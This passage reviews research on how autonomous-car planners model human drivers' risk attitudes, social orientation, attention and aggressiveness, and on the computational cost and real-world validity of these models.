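A selfish driver can also be timid. If the driver in the merging example cares nothing about the car's delay but dreads a near miss, the penalty for pressing on when the car goes might be 6 instead of 1. Their SVO angle is still 0°, but they now yield if the car goes, because the penalty for yielding is only 2. Aggressiveness combines little regard for other people's progress with a willingness to accept thin safety margins. SVO captures only the regard for other people, while the weight between efficiency and safety in other driver models captures the attitude to margins. An altruistic driver can also be dangerous, for instance by braking hard on a motorway to let someone in.

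Chandra, Wang and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, represent the attitude to danger as a taste for risk, which they infer from driving style. Their software watches a driver for 5 seconds and scores behaviour such as speeding, overtaking and zigzagging. A straight-line formula converts the score into a risk parameter $\theta$. If $C$ is the uncertain cost of an action, the driver minimizes

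$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\theta C}\bigr].$$

Drivers with a positive $\theta$ give extra weight to bad outcomes, and those with a negative $\theta$ give them less weight. Suppose yielding has a certain cost of 2, while pressing on has a 10% chance of a cost of 10 and otherwise no cost. The average cost of pressing on is 1, but a driver with $\theta = 0.5$ treats it as 5.5 and yields, whereas a driver with $\theta = -0.5$ treats it as 0.2 and presses on.

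Chandra and colleagues showed 27 people one simulated drive from a risk-seeking driver and one from a risk-averse driver, and 26 correctly picked the aggressive one. But assuming in the planner that every driver was risk-neutral changed the closest distance between the cars by at most 10%, or about 4 centimetres, which is too little to support their claim of safer navigation. They also measured driving style in one simulator and planned in another, so the driver never responded to the planned manoeuvres.

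### Who goes first?

With the timid, selfish driver, the merge has two equilibria. Either the car goes and the driver yields, or the car waits and the driver presses on. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) found that a step-by-step version of the game could explain how pedestrians behaved towards a real autonomous vehicle in a controlled experiment.

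A planner facing two equilibria must predict which one will occur. It can do so with a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, in which one player commits to an action and the other makes the best reply. If the car leads, it goes first and the timid driver yields, and the reverse happens if the driver leads. This works where the order is obvious, as at a four-way stop where one car arrives first. Schwarting and colleagues chose a Nash equilibrium instead because it is often unclear who leads. Calderone and Oishi also point out that the planner developed by Sadigh and colleagues, which always treats the car as the leader, can cut drivers off or block them.

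Level-k models drop the idea that both players reason their way to an equilibrium. A level-0 player ignores what the other will do, a level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, and a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 player. In the merge with the timid, selfish driver, this gives:

| Level of reasoning | Autonomous car | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes | Presses on |
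| 1 | Waits | Yields |
| 2 | Goes | Presses on |

If the car and the driver both reason at level 1, both hold back, and if both reason at level 2, they compete for the same gap. Higher levels don't make a player steadily bolder or more careful, so a planner using this model has to estimate the driver's level and then reason exactly one level higher.

The meaning of the levels depends on how the modeller defines level 0. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines a level-0 driver as one who treats all other vehicles as stationary obstacles, and describes the resulting behaviour as aggressive. *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) has a level-0 driver in the main lane hold a constant speed, and says that this captures inattentive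 drivers. A merging car should treat these two kinds of driver differently, although both are labelled level 0.

Wang and colleagues also gave their level-2 drivers an SVO angle and used the combined model to look for situations in which a merging car fails. In one simulation, a cooperative driver slowed to let the merging car in. The merging car, which followed simple rules, misread the other driver's slowing. It accelerated, coasted, then braked hard, and the two cars crashed.

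### Inferring social parameters during a merge

*Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that estimates how selfish a driver is separately from what the driver wants for themselves. A driver can be altruistic, prosocial, egoistic or competitive, and can put different weights on keeping a safe distance, arriving sooner and avoiding effort. The planner considers 22 combinations of these. An egoist who wants to arrive sooner may overtake, while an egoist who dislikes effort will hold their speed and ignore the merging car.

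At each step, the planner updates its belief about the driver by Bayes' rule. It then predicts what the driver will do over the next 6 seconds and searches the car's possible manoeuvres. A neural network imitates the driver model to reduce computing time. In one simulation with an altruistic driver, the car began to merge behind the driver, but when the driver slowed down, it accelerated to merge ahead instead.

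Li and colleagues tested the planner on 75 merges from the HighD motorway recordings. It completed all 75 without a collision and took less time than the human drivers had. However, the recorded cars couldn't respond to it. In one case, a driver had changed lanes to make room for the original merging car, and the planner used that space without having to negotiate for it.

In another 200 simulated merges, the other drivers could react to the car, and the proportion willing to yield varied. The planner again succeeded every time, even when nobody was willing to yield, although merges were quicker on average when more drivers were. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Li and colleagues didn't compare the planner with one that skipped the social inference, so the results show that the whole system works in simulation but not how much the inference contributes.

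### Persuading a driver to yield

The planner by He and colleagues tries to influence whether the other driver yields. Their model gives each driver the role of leader, who intends to go first, or follower, who intends to yield. The simulated human watches the autonomous car, judges which role it has taken, and may switch to the opposite one. The car can therefore act like a leader to try to get the human to follow. It plans with branch MPC and rejects any plan with more than a 2% predicted chance of breaking its safety distance.

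In the test, two cars approached a junction from about 20 metres away at about 4 m/s, and whichever reached the line first had priority. The table shows how often the autonomous car got there first, over 1,000 runs for each row, when the human began as a leader:

| Autonomous car's planner | Human's real chance of switching | Chance the planner assumes | Autonomous car first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary leader-follower model | 100% | – | 0% |
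| Persuasive | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Persuasive | 30% | 100% | 78.1% |
| Persuasive | 100% | 98% | 78.9% |
| Persuasive | 100% | 95% | 0% |

No run broke the safety distance. The jump between the last two rows comes from the 2% limit. If the planner estimates a 5% chance that the human won't back down, trying to persuade them is too risky, so the car gives way.

This is a serious obstacle outside a simulation, because a planner could rarely be 98% sure that a stranger will back down. The car was most persuasive when its planner assumed success, even if the human was much less willing to switch than assumed. That overconfidence did no harm here, perhaps because a simulated human who didn't switch at once could do so a moment later. He and colleagues have not yet tested the planner with people.

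### A driver who isn't playing

All these games assume that the players can see each other, and Wang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for their merging scenario. A driver looking at a phone can't choose a best reply to an autonomous car they don't know is there. Their angle makes no difference, since even a perfect altruist can't yield to a car they haven't noticed.

Suppose an attentive driver would certainly yield if the car went, but a distracted one would hit it. If the planner counts a collision as 1,000 seconds of delay and waiting adds 8 seconds, going is worthwhile only if the chance of distraction is below 0.8%. A planner that considers only the game between the car and an attentive driver treats that chance as zero, so it goes even when the risk is too high.

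Estimating social parameters can hide a driver's inattention. In Li and colleagues' model, the best match for a distracted driver travelling at constant speed may be an egoist who dislikes effort. The forecast will be accurate for a while, because both keep the same speed. But the modelled egoist avoids collisions, because a collision eliminates their reward, so the planner will predict that the driver reacts if the cars get too close, which a distracted driver may not do.

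A better approach is to include, among the possible driver types, one that never responds to the car. Wang and colleagues' level-0 driver, who holds a constant speed, could be that type. The planner would then keep some probability on the driver being unresponsive, and would commit to a short gap only after seeing a reaction.

### Do people exploit cars that yield?

A driver who sees the autonomous car may know that it always yields. In the original merging example, a driver who is certain that the car will wait should keep going unless they give the car's delay a weight of at least 0.6.

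Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, used an online game to test whether people would take advantage of an autonomous car that backs off. Participants drove towards a one-lane bridge while a virtual autonomous car approached from the other side, and the closer car had right of way. They played 20 rounds and lost a cent for every two seconds they took. In 18 of the rounds, the autonomous car always reversed off the bridge to avoid a collision. About 15% of participants never took advantage of the car. The others tended to force it back at every opportunity once they discovered that it would reverse. Of this group, 32% called their own driving fair, while 91% said the car's was.

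Another 37 participants faced a car that retaliated. If they forced it back in one round, it crawled across the bridge in the next, blocking them for about 18 seconds and sounding its horn. Most of those who had forced it back stopped doing so after a few rounds. Retaliation works in this game because the same players keep meeting. On a motorway, a driver who has forced the car back is soon gone, and blocking the road to punish them would be dangerous. Cooper and colleagues' results show that people will exploit a submissive car, but they can't be used to estimate how often people would do so on a real road, because participants were earning money in a game where nobody could get hurt.

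Evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* found that drivers cut in closer to Waymo's cars than to human-driven ones, even when the cars being cut in on had similar speeds. The study suggests that drivers may be exploiting a car that won't contest the gap, or may have correctly judged that it brakes reliably. Two further findings weaken the case for exploitation. Gaps of under 5 metres were less common in front of the Waymo cars, at 9.1% of cut-ins compared with 14.4% for human-driven cars. Drivers cutting in were also typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car, compared with 4 km/h for human-driven cars, and a faster driver needs less room because the gap is already opening. In a field experiment that the study cites, Soni and colleagues found that people accepted smaller gaps around an autonomous car, and attributed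 this to the car's defensive driving.

A car that sometimes refuses to yield can still be exploited by drivers who know that it will always brake to avoid a crash. In the driving simulator experiment in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023), an autonomous car at a T-junction may decide not to stop, but it makes an emergency stop if the human driver doesn't stop either. A driver who learned this could go every time. The planner of any car that always brakes to avoid a crash should allow for drivers who force their way through.

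## How much behavioural detail can a planner afford?

A driver model may already include eight IDM and MOBIL parameters, lapses of attention and a social value orientation before it allows for drivers who force their way through. Each addition makes the model more realistic but gives the planner more to compute. A computation is tractable if the car's own hardware can finish it in the time available, which is often a fraction of a second.

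### Counting the possibilities

On the simulated freeway used by Sunberg and Kochenderfer, the autonomous car shares the road with up to ten others, and each driver has eight hidden parameters. That makes 80 hidden numbers. Replacing the eight with a single aggressiveness leaves ten. The saving is far larger when measured in combinations, which the table counts on a coarse grid:

| What the planner tracks for each driver | Hidden values for ten cars | Combinations |
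|---|---|---|
| Eight parameters, five values each | 80 | 8 × 10⁵⁵ |
| Aggressiveness (five values) and attention (two values) | 20 | 10 billion |
| Aggressiveness (five values) | 10 | 9.8 million |
| Timid or aggressive | 10 | 1,024 |

A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need 0.01 seconds for aggressiveness alone and 10 seconds for aggressiveness and attention together. With all eight parameters, it could not finish in a practical amount of time.

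Planners get round this by sampling. The accuracy of an average over random samples depends on how many samples there are, not on how many hidden numbers each one contains. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's search ran 1,000 simulations per decision. If a manoeuvre causes a hard brake 10% of the time, 1,000 simulations of it will typically estimate that figure to within about one percentage point, whether the drivers have ten hidden numbers or 80. But the search has to divide its simulations among up to ten actions. An even split would leave 100 for each and triple the typical error, and every further step into the future leaves fewer samples for each estimate.

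Extra parameters are harder for the particle filter to handle, because it has to find the right values as well as average over them. Sunberg and Kochenderfer used 5,000 guesses per car to track all eight parameters and 2,000 to track aggressiveness alone. The five-value grid allows 390,625 combinations of the eight parameters for each driver, so 5,000 guesses can cover at most 1.3% of them. For aggressiveness alone, 2,000 guesses spread evenly between 0 and 1 are only 0.0005 apart.

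### What the complexity results imply

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning in a finite-horizon POMDP, where part of the state is hidden, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the solution takes. A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. An exact method that was fast for every finite-horizon POMDP would therefore lead to fast methods for every problem in PSPACE, including the NP-complete problems, for which no fast method is known.

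Planning can take far more computation when part of the state is hidden. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) point out in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that a planner that sees the whole state can find the best plan in time proportional to $K^4$, where the numbers of states, actions and time steps are all at most $K$. When part of the state is hidden, the right action may depend on everything that has happened so far. With ten actions and five distinguishable reactions at each step, there are about 312 million possible histories after five steps.

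Planning from beliefs instead of histories avoids the rapid growth in the number of histories, but the number of possible beliefs also grows rapidly with the number of drivers. Suppose a planner tracks ten drivers, each timid or aggressive, and stores probabilities in steps of 10%. There are 1,024 combinations of driver types and about 4 × 10²³ ways to spread the probability over them. If the planner treats the drivers as independent, it needs only one probability for each driver, and the number of possible beliefs falls to 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion.

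The theorem concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out a good plan for an ordinary merge. Dobson and colleagues note that approximate planning is also hard in the worst case, and that even finding the best plan based only on the current observation is NP-hard. However, structure in a particular problem can make planning easier.

They identify one such structure, in which a rule for guessing the hidden state from the latest observation is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is. Over enough steps, at least one guess is almost certainly right, which lets the planner summarise the history compactly. For a fixed $\rho$, their method gets close to the best plan in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. The exponent in their bound is proportional to $1/\rho$.

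Dobson and colleagues don't discuss driving, but their condition shows why it is so hard to plan around many drivers whose traits are difficult to observe. If one observation of a driver reveals whether they are timid or aggressive 90% of the time, a planner that observes ten independent drivers once each classifies them all correctly with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35, and $1/\rho$ is about 3. If the observations reveal nothing, the planner has to guess, the probability falls to 1 in 1,024, and $1/\rho$ is 1,024. A driver holding a steady speed reveals almost nothing. Real planning may be easier than that figure suggests, because evidence about a lasting trait accumulates and the condition is only one of several that can make a problem easier.

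### What each economy gives up

In practice, planners simplify the problem before solving it. Representing each driver's behaviour with a single aggressiveness number simplifies it most, and loses little information if drivers' habits do vary together.

Sorting drivers into two types simplifies further, but it makes the planner's belief ambiguous. A 50% probability for each type may mean that the planner has no information about the driver, or that it has watched a moderate driver for a minute. More observation would help in the first case. In the second, the evidence may keep shifting the belief back and forth, and a planner that waits for it to settle uses up the ramp for no benefit.

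Sunberg and Kochenderfer run a separate filter for each car, so observing one driver doesn't change their planner's estimate of another. Suppose that half of all drivers are aggressive, but two neighbouring drivers on the same road match 80% of the time. Once the planner has identified one driver as aggressive, the chance that a neighbour is too should rise from 50% to 80%, but separate filters leave it at 50%. The AAA Foundation's survey suggests that neighbouring drivers tend to be alike, so this loss could matter. Varying the filters' starting belief by area would recover much of it with almost no extra computation.

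Their simulation also covers only 50 metres of road in front of the autonomous car and 50 metres behind it. At 25 m/s, their timid driver settles 92 metres behind the car ahead. If that driver is level with the autonomous car, the car ahead is outside the modelled stretch, so the planner predicts that the driver will accelerate at about 0.3 m/s², as if the road were clear. An aggressive driver approaching at 38.9 m/s closes a 50-metre gap to an autonomous car travelling at 25 m/s in 3.6 seconds. The simulated traffic has the same boundary as the planner's model, so neither problem affects the published results.

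Shortening the planning horizon reduces computation in a tree search more than any other change. With ten possible actions every 0.75 seconds, there are 10,000 action sequences over 3 seconds and 100 million over 6. But a 3-second search may not capture the benefit of slowing down now to merge behind a lorry 6 seconds later.

Another way to save computing time is to add up the dangers from different cars instead of considering their combinations. *Hierarchical Learned Risk-Aware Planning Framework for Human Driving Modeling* (Ludlow, Lyu and Dolan, 2024) predicts six possible paths for each nearby vehicle, weights each path by its probability, and adds the results into a map of risk along the road. Ten cars then require 60 paths instead of about 60 million combinations. The planner looks for the route with the least total risk and rejects any point where the risk exceeds a maximum, which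 a modeller can raise to represent a bolder driver. The map can't show that one car will move over only if another does, and the predicted paths stay the same whatever the planning car does.

These simplifications don't have to apply equally to every car. A planner on the ramp could distinguish five levels of aggressiveness and two of attention for the driver alongside, but only two types for each of the other nine drivers. That makes 5,120 combinations, only five times as many as with two types for all ten.

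### Why changing attention is expensive

Most planners hold a driver's traits fixed while they look ahead, so they need to simulate only one future per type for each sequence of their own actions, apart from small random variations. If a driver can switch between attentive and distracted at every step, the number of possible attention histories doubles with each step. Over ten steps, a single driver has 1,024 possible histories, the same as the number of combinations for ten drivers who each stay either attentive or distracted throughout. Ten drivers who can all switch have $2^{100}$ joint histories, or about 10³⁰.

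A filter that estimates attention from past observations avoids this growth. It needs only the current probability of distraction, because the car's past positions have already been observed. A planner has to predict the car's future positions, which depend on when the driver looks away. A driver who is distracted for the first two seconds of a merge will end up in a different place from one who is distracted for the last two, even if both have looked back at the road by the end.

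Drivers tend to stay attentive or inattentive from one second to the next, so a planner can leave out many unlikely attention histories. In the earlier filter example, an attentive driver has a 5% chance per second of losing attention, and an inattentive driver has a 20% chance of regaining it. Five one-second steps give 32 possible histories. The ten with at most one change account for 95% of the probability, whichever state the driver starts in. A planner that considers only those ten does less than a third of the computation and mostly leaves out short glances away and back.

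Random sampling is the usual alternative, but it tends to miss rare events. In the earlier merging example, where a collision counted as 1,000 seconds of delay, a 0.8% chance that the driver was distracted made going ahead a bad choice. A planner that samples 100 futures has a 45% chance of drawing none in which the driver is distracted, and it would then go ahead as if there were no risk. The planner can avoid this without more samples by deliberately including some futures with a distracted driver and reducing their weight to offset the oversampling.

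### Moving the work into training

A neural network can do much of the computation before the car goes on the road. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' particle filter needed 30 seconds for a 5-second scene because it tested its guesses from scratch for every driver. A trained network produces an estimate in one pass from a few seconds of motion, but training it can take a lot of computation. The learned planner in *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* was trained for ten million steps of 0.1 seconds in each round, or nearly 12 days of simulated driving.

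Replacing a particle filter with a network also changes where errors are likely. The network has learned to interpret only the kinds of motion in its training data, and a planner searching through possible manoeuvres will often simulate situations that nobody recorded.

Modellers can have the network estimate either a named parameter or an unlabelled latent variable. A named parameter, such as a time gap of 1.2 seconds, is easier to interpret because it has units and a place in a formula. A latent variable is a number the network learns because it helps with prediction, and it may mix temperament, traffic density and anything else that was useful.

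Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Interpretable Model for Driver Behavior Prediction with Inductive Biases*, compared the two on a simulated ramp. Their Neural Intelligent Driver Model watches 3 seconds of motion, compresses it into six latent numbers and converts those into five IDM parameters. For each parameter, the network's output $x$ passes through

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{timid}} + \frac{\lambda_{\text{aggressive}} - \lambda_{\text{timid}}}{1 + e^{-\delta x}},$$

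where $\delta$ sets the steepness of the curve. The result always lies between the timid and aggressive limits, so the network can't produce a desired speed outside 15 to 25 m/s, whatever motion it sees. It also can't describe a real driver outside that range.

The model calculates two IDM accelerations, $f_l$ for following the car ahead and $f_m$ for making room for the merging car, and blends them with weights that add up to 1:

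$$a = w_l f_l + w_m f_m.$$

If $f_l$ is 0.5 m/s² and $f_m$ is −3 m/s², a driver with $w_m = 0.2$ brakes at only 0.2 m/s², and one with $w_m = 0.9$ brakes at 2.65 m/s². The network estimates the five IDM parameters once and holds them fixed, but recalculates the weights at every step. This lets attention change with little computation, because the network supplies one set of weights per step and the planner doesn't have to branch.

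Arbabi and colleagues call these weights attention, but a low $w_m$ could describe either a driver who hasn't noticed the merging car or one who has seen it and refuses to yield. Because the weights add up to 1, a driver who ignores the merging car must be watching the car ahead, so the model can't represent someone looking at a phone.

The closest comparison is with a version that has the same design but no IDM and converts its latent variables directly into accelerations. The two were about equally accurate, and both beat three simpler networks, by a larger margin at longer range. Arbabi and colleagues give no running times, but evaluating the IDM takes only a few arithmetic operations per step, so the version with the IDM should be almost as fast.

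The named version was safer and easier to interpret. It was trained to predict 5 seconds ahead and tested over 7, and its simulated drivers collided in 0.9% of 2,100 runs, compared with 2.4% for the version without the IDM and 10.5% for another network with unlabelled latent variables. The runs repeated 210 scenes ten times each, so a few difficult scenes could account for much of the difference. The named version also grouped drivers by aggressiveness far more clearly in its latent variables, although it was not given their aggressiveness in training. Arbabi and colleagues think this is because its parameters stay fixed for the whole prediction, whereas the version without the IDM can adjust its output at every step.

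An easily interpreted parameter can still be estimated inaccurately. In one merge with an aggressive driver, the network estimated the desired speed, time gap and braking well, but the minimum distance and maximum acceleration less accurately. The error in minimum distance had little effect on the forecast because that parameter matters mainly in traffic jams, but it could mislead a planner a minute later if traffic had stopped.

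The test also favoured the named version because the simulated drivers followed the IDM. That version's network had the correct formula built in and only had to estimate its parameters. Real drivers follow no formula, so a network that isn't tied to one could do better with them.

### A network that keeps adjusting the traits

In *Combining Model-Based Controllers and Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Traffic Simulation*, Chen, Ji and colleagues trained a network using recordings of real motorway traffic from the HighD dataset. The network repeatedly adjusts a driver's IDM parameters, the target lane and the settings of a simple steering controller as the traffic changes. A second network was trained to distinguish simulated driving from recorded driving, and the first received a higher reward when its driving was harder to distinguish from the recordings.

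They compared it with fixed IDM drivers and with a driver learned entirely from data, over 40 scenes:

| Driver model | Collisions per driver | Time spent off the road |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, default values | 1.3% | 0% |
| IDM, values from the network | 2.3% | 0% |
| IDM, values from a particle filter | 2.6% | 0% |
| Learned entirely from data | 4.9% | 17.4% |
| IDM, values fitted offline | 7.1% | 0% |

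The network's speeds were closer to the recordings than those of any other model, and its positions were about as close as those of the purely learned driver. Without a built-in steering rule, the purely learned driver sometimes left the road. However, how well a formula avoids collisions depends on its parameter values. The default IDM was the safest because it keeps generous gaps, which people often don't, while the IDM fitted offline crashed more than the model with no formula.

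Chen and colleagues built this model to populate traffic simulations, and it would need changes for use in a planner. Since the network can set a new time gap at any moment, its "traits" describe how someone is driving now, given the traffic around them. They do not depend on how that person treated the last car that tried to merge.

### Reinforcement learning with inferred labels

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, can replace the search as well as the filter. In *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation*, one network labels each driver as conservative or aggressive and as yielding or not. A second network uses these labels and the observed motion to choose a target speed of 0, 1 or 4.5 m/s for a left turn across traffic. Deciding takes little computation because the car doesn't simulate possible futures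 for each action.

Adding the labels raised the average share of turns completed by 76.9% compared with the same kind of learner without them. Keeping the two networks separate worked best. The driving network received the true labels from the simulator during training, so early labelling mistakes didn't affect what it learned. In the tests, it used the inferred labels.

In another test, randomly relabelling half of the apparently conservative drivers as aggressive led the car to have fewer collisions but run out of time more often. Relabelling aggressive drivers as conservative caused more collisions. These results show that the labels affect what the car does, which is better evidence of a readable planner than a label on a screen would be.

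The labels helped even when the share of aggressive drivers rose from the 50% used in training to 70% or 90%. This is a limited test of unfamiliar traffic, because the two driver types stayed the same. The method also needs true labels for training, which only a simulator can provide. The network learns to recognize the modeller's definition of aggressiveness, which here was a 90% chance of not yielding, a desired speed up to 0.6 m/s higher and a somewhat shorter gap. Most of the remaining collisions came from wrong labels and inaccurate predictions of other cars' paths.

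### How MPCFormer spends 200 milliseconds

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *MPCFormer*, divide the work between a network and model predictive control. The network looks at the recent motion of the autonomous car and six neighbours, and estimates how each vehicle's movements affect the others. The controller then plans with the equation

$$X_{t+1} = X_t + \Delta t\,\bigl[\mathcal{A}_t X_t + \mathcal{B}_{\text{ego},t}U_{\text{ego},t} + \mathcal{B}_{\text{surr},t}U_{\text{surr},t} + \mathcal{C}_t(X_t - X_{t-1})\bigr].$$

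Here $X$ holds the positions, speeds and headings of all seven vehicles, $U_{\text{ego}}$ is the autonomous car's planned acceleration and steering, and $U_{\text{surr}}$ is the network's prediction of the other drivers' actions. Vehicle physics determines $\mathcal{A}$ and part of each $\mathcal{B}$. The network supplies the rest of each $\mathcal{B}$ and all of $\mathcal{C}$, which represent the drivers' influence on one another. Once those values are set, the equation is linear, so the controller can solve it quickly.

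The car makes a new plan every 200 milliseconds. On a laptop, the two stages took this long:

| Planning horizon | Network | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 51.1 ms | 24.9 ms |
| 3 seconds | 57.4 ms | 61.0 ms |
| 5 seconds | 59.6 ms | 95.0 ms |

Each extra second of planning horizon adds roughly 20 milliseconds to the total computation time, so the same laptop could probably plan about 7 seconds ahead before missing the deadline. With a search tree, each extra second would multiply the computation.

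MPCFormer stays within its time limit partly by ignoring uncertainty. The network predicts several possible reactions and their probabilities, but the controller uses only the most likely one. If the network gives a 60% chance that a driver will yield, the car plans as if they will. Solving for two reactions one after the other would take about 250 milliseconds at the 5-second horizon, which is already too long. Two reactions from each of six drivers make 64 combinations, which would take about 6 seconds. Frequent replanning limits the damage because the car can revise its plan a fifth of a second later, but replanning can't undo a commitment to a closing gap.

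Hu and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials in each of six kinds of traffic, in which the car had to cross three lanes to reach an exit. MPCFormer succeeded in 94.7% of trials and collided in 0.5%. A planner trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 71% and collided in 20%, and one based on the IDM and MOBIL succeeded in 39% and collided in about 18%. None of the three estimated drivers' dispositions, so the comparison supports predicting drivers' reactions but is not evidence for leaving out named traits such as aggressiveness. Hu and colleagues list the lack of explicit driving styles among MPCFormer's limitations.

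The MPCFormer paper calls its model explainable because the learned matrices show how strongly one vehicle affects another. In one example, the autonomous car's influence was 0.70 on the car ahead and 0.26 on the car behind. When the autonomous car's path was altered so that it sped up and changed lanes, the model predicted that the car ahead would travel 4.1 metres further. That may be a real reaction, but in recorded traffic a car and the one in front of it often speed up together because the queue is moving. A low influence value is just as hard to interpret, because the driver may be distracted, determined not to yield, or too far away to be affected.

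Three of the MPCFormer researchers work for the Chinese technology company Baidu, but the team tested the method on recordings and in simulation, and does not report using it in a vehicle on the road. Research planners like these therefore don't show whether commercial autonomous cars use explicit disposition parameters. Watching a commercial car wouldn't settle the question either, because one that drops back for a tailgater could be using a named aggressiveness value, an unlabelled variable inside a neural network, or only a forecast of the next few seconds.

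## How closely do these models match real drivers?

A driver model can match real drivers in several ways, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. It may reproduce trajectories, the position of each car over time. It may predict decisions, such as whether a driver yields or changes lane. Its disposition parameter may also measure the trait it is named after, so that drivers with high aggressiveness values tend to press for space.

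A model that assumes every car keeps its speed can forecast positions well, as it did on German motorways, but it can never predict that a driver will brake to let another car in. A model with a yielding threshold could predict that decision correctly and still be wrong about the car's final position by 10 metres. Either model might help a planner even if none of its parameters describes the driver beyond the next few seconds.

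A forecast can also be absurd even when its average position error is small. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022), in *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, give the example of a predicted path that runs slightly to one side of the real one and hits a car in the next lane. They therefore recommend first checking whether the model predicts the right manoeuvre (tactical behaviour). If it does, they then check how the model carries out the manoeuvre, such as how much room it leaves (operational behaviour).

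### A reward-based model on German motorways

Siebinga and colleagues tried this procedure on a driver model that Sadigh and colleagues had used in a planner. The model assumes that a driver chooses actions to maximize a reward

$$R = \theta_1 (v - v_d)^2 + \theta_2\,\phi_{\text{lane}} + \theta_3\,\phi_{\text{edge}} + \theta_4\,\phi_{\text{collision}},$$

where $v_d$ is the desired speed and the three $\phi$ terms depend on how close the car is to the centre of a lane, the edge of the road and another vehicle. The weights $\theta$ describe the individual driver. Inverse reinforcement learning finds them by searching for the weights that best explain how that person drove.

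The recordings came from HighD, whose drones filmed drivers without their knowledge. The researchers extracted all 5,581 single lane changes to the left. The fitting procedure failed on 2,302 of these, or 41%, mostly because it seemed to be trying to reward drivers for straying from their desired speed. For each of the other 3,279, it produced a separate set of weights. The researchers then put a simulated driver with those weights at the start of the same lane change and told it exactly where the surrounding cars would go. These were about the easiest conditions the model could have had, and this is what the simulated drivers did:

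| Outcome | Simulated drivers | Real drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 40.2% | 100% |
| Collided | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 15.0% | 0% |

If the failed fits count as misses, the model reproduced only 24% of the lane changes. Every driver in the sample changed lane, so a rule that always predicted a lane change would have scored 100%, and the 40.2% figure doesn't show whether the model can tell who will change lane and who won't. The collisions and road departures are a more serious problem, since no sensible model should produce them in two cases out of five.

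The simulated drivers who changed lane left a smaller safety margin than the real ones. On average, they crossed the line while closing on the car ahead at a rate equivalent to a collision in about 2.1 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for real drivers. Their time gap was 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 for real drivers. Both differences are statistically clear but small compared with the variation among drivers. Simulated drivers who stayed in lane tailgated, whereas real drivers following another car drift back and forth around their preferred gap. A planner using this model could therefore overestimate other drivers' aggressiveness and drive too cautiously.

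### How fitting to real data made the model worse

Many of the collisions came from the way the fitting procedure handled ordinary driving. The collision term puts a penalty zone of fixed size around every vehicle, and a person who moves into a normal gap in the left lane enters that zone. The procedure can fit this behaviour only by giving the person a low collision weight, as if they cared little about collisions.

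The simulated driver then uses that weight in the same situation. Entering the zone still carries a penalty, so the driver stays in the right-hand lane. It puts so little weight on avoiding a collision that it runs into the slower car ahead. With hand-picked weights, Siebinga and colleagues would have expected only the timing of the lane change to be wrong.

Sadigh and colleagues represented distracted drivers by lowering the collision weight. On the motorway, however, attentive people making routine lane changes could also get low weights, because the penalty zone poorly described what drivers consider dangerous. A planner that treated a low weight as a sign of distraction might therefore misclassify ordinary drivers as distracted.

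One weakness of the test is that the simulated drivers planned only 0.2 seconds ahead. A driver who pulls into a slow left lane to pass a lorry further on gains nothing within that time, so no set of weights could reproduce the manoeuvre. Siebinga and colleagues left longer horizons for later work, and they didn't measure how much the bad forecasts would harm a planner's performance. They suggest replacing the distance-based penalty with one based on time to collision, and point out that the IDM, which many planners use to predict individual drivers, needs the same kind of validation.

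### A merging model based on risk

The same researchers proposed an alternative for merging in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023). In their model, each driver has a plan for their own speed and a belief about where the other car will be over the next few seconds. Drivers form this belief by watching how the other car moves, so a driver who brakes early communicates an intention to yield. The perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap.

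Each driver also has a personal upper limit on that risk, which is the model's disposition parameter. If the risk goes above the limit, the driver makes a new plan to bring it down. For example, if the perceived risk reaches 40%, a driver with a limit of 30% makes a new plan, while a driver with a limit of 60% carries on, leaving the other car to reduce the risk. Once the risk has stayed below a second, lower limit for a while, the driver returns to their preferred speed. Unlike the game models, this one doesn't assume that people work out the best response to each other.

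The data came from nine pairs of people who completed 990 merges in a simulator with a view from above. The cars approached at about 10 m/s, neither had right of way, and the drivers could use the pedals but not steer. The model matched several features of their behaviour:

- **Collisions**: 29 simulated merges ended in a collision, compared with 28 human ones.
- **Gaps**: the average gap at the merge point was 4.8 metres in the model and 4.5 metres for people.
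- **Order**: the model reproduced the tendency of the driver with a head start to merge first, and most of the differences in how much each member of a pair did to avoid a crash.

The model was much less accurate about individual gaps. Even the same pair of drivers, starting from the same positions and speeds, left gaps of 0 to 9 metres. In one set of starting conditions, a simulated driver came to a complete stop in two out of ten merges, which no human driver did.

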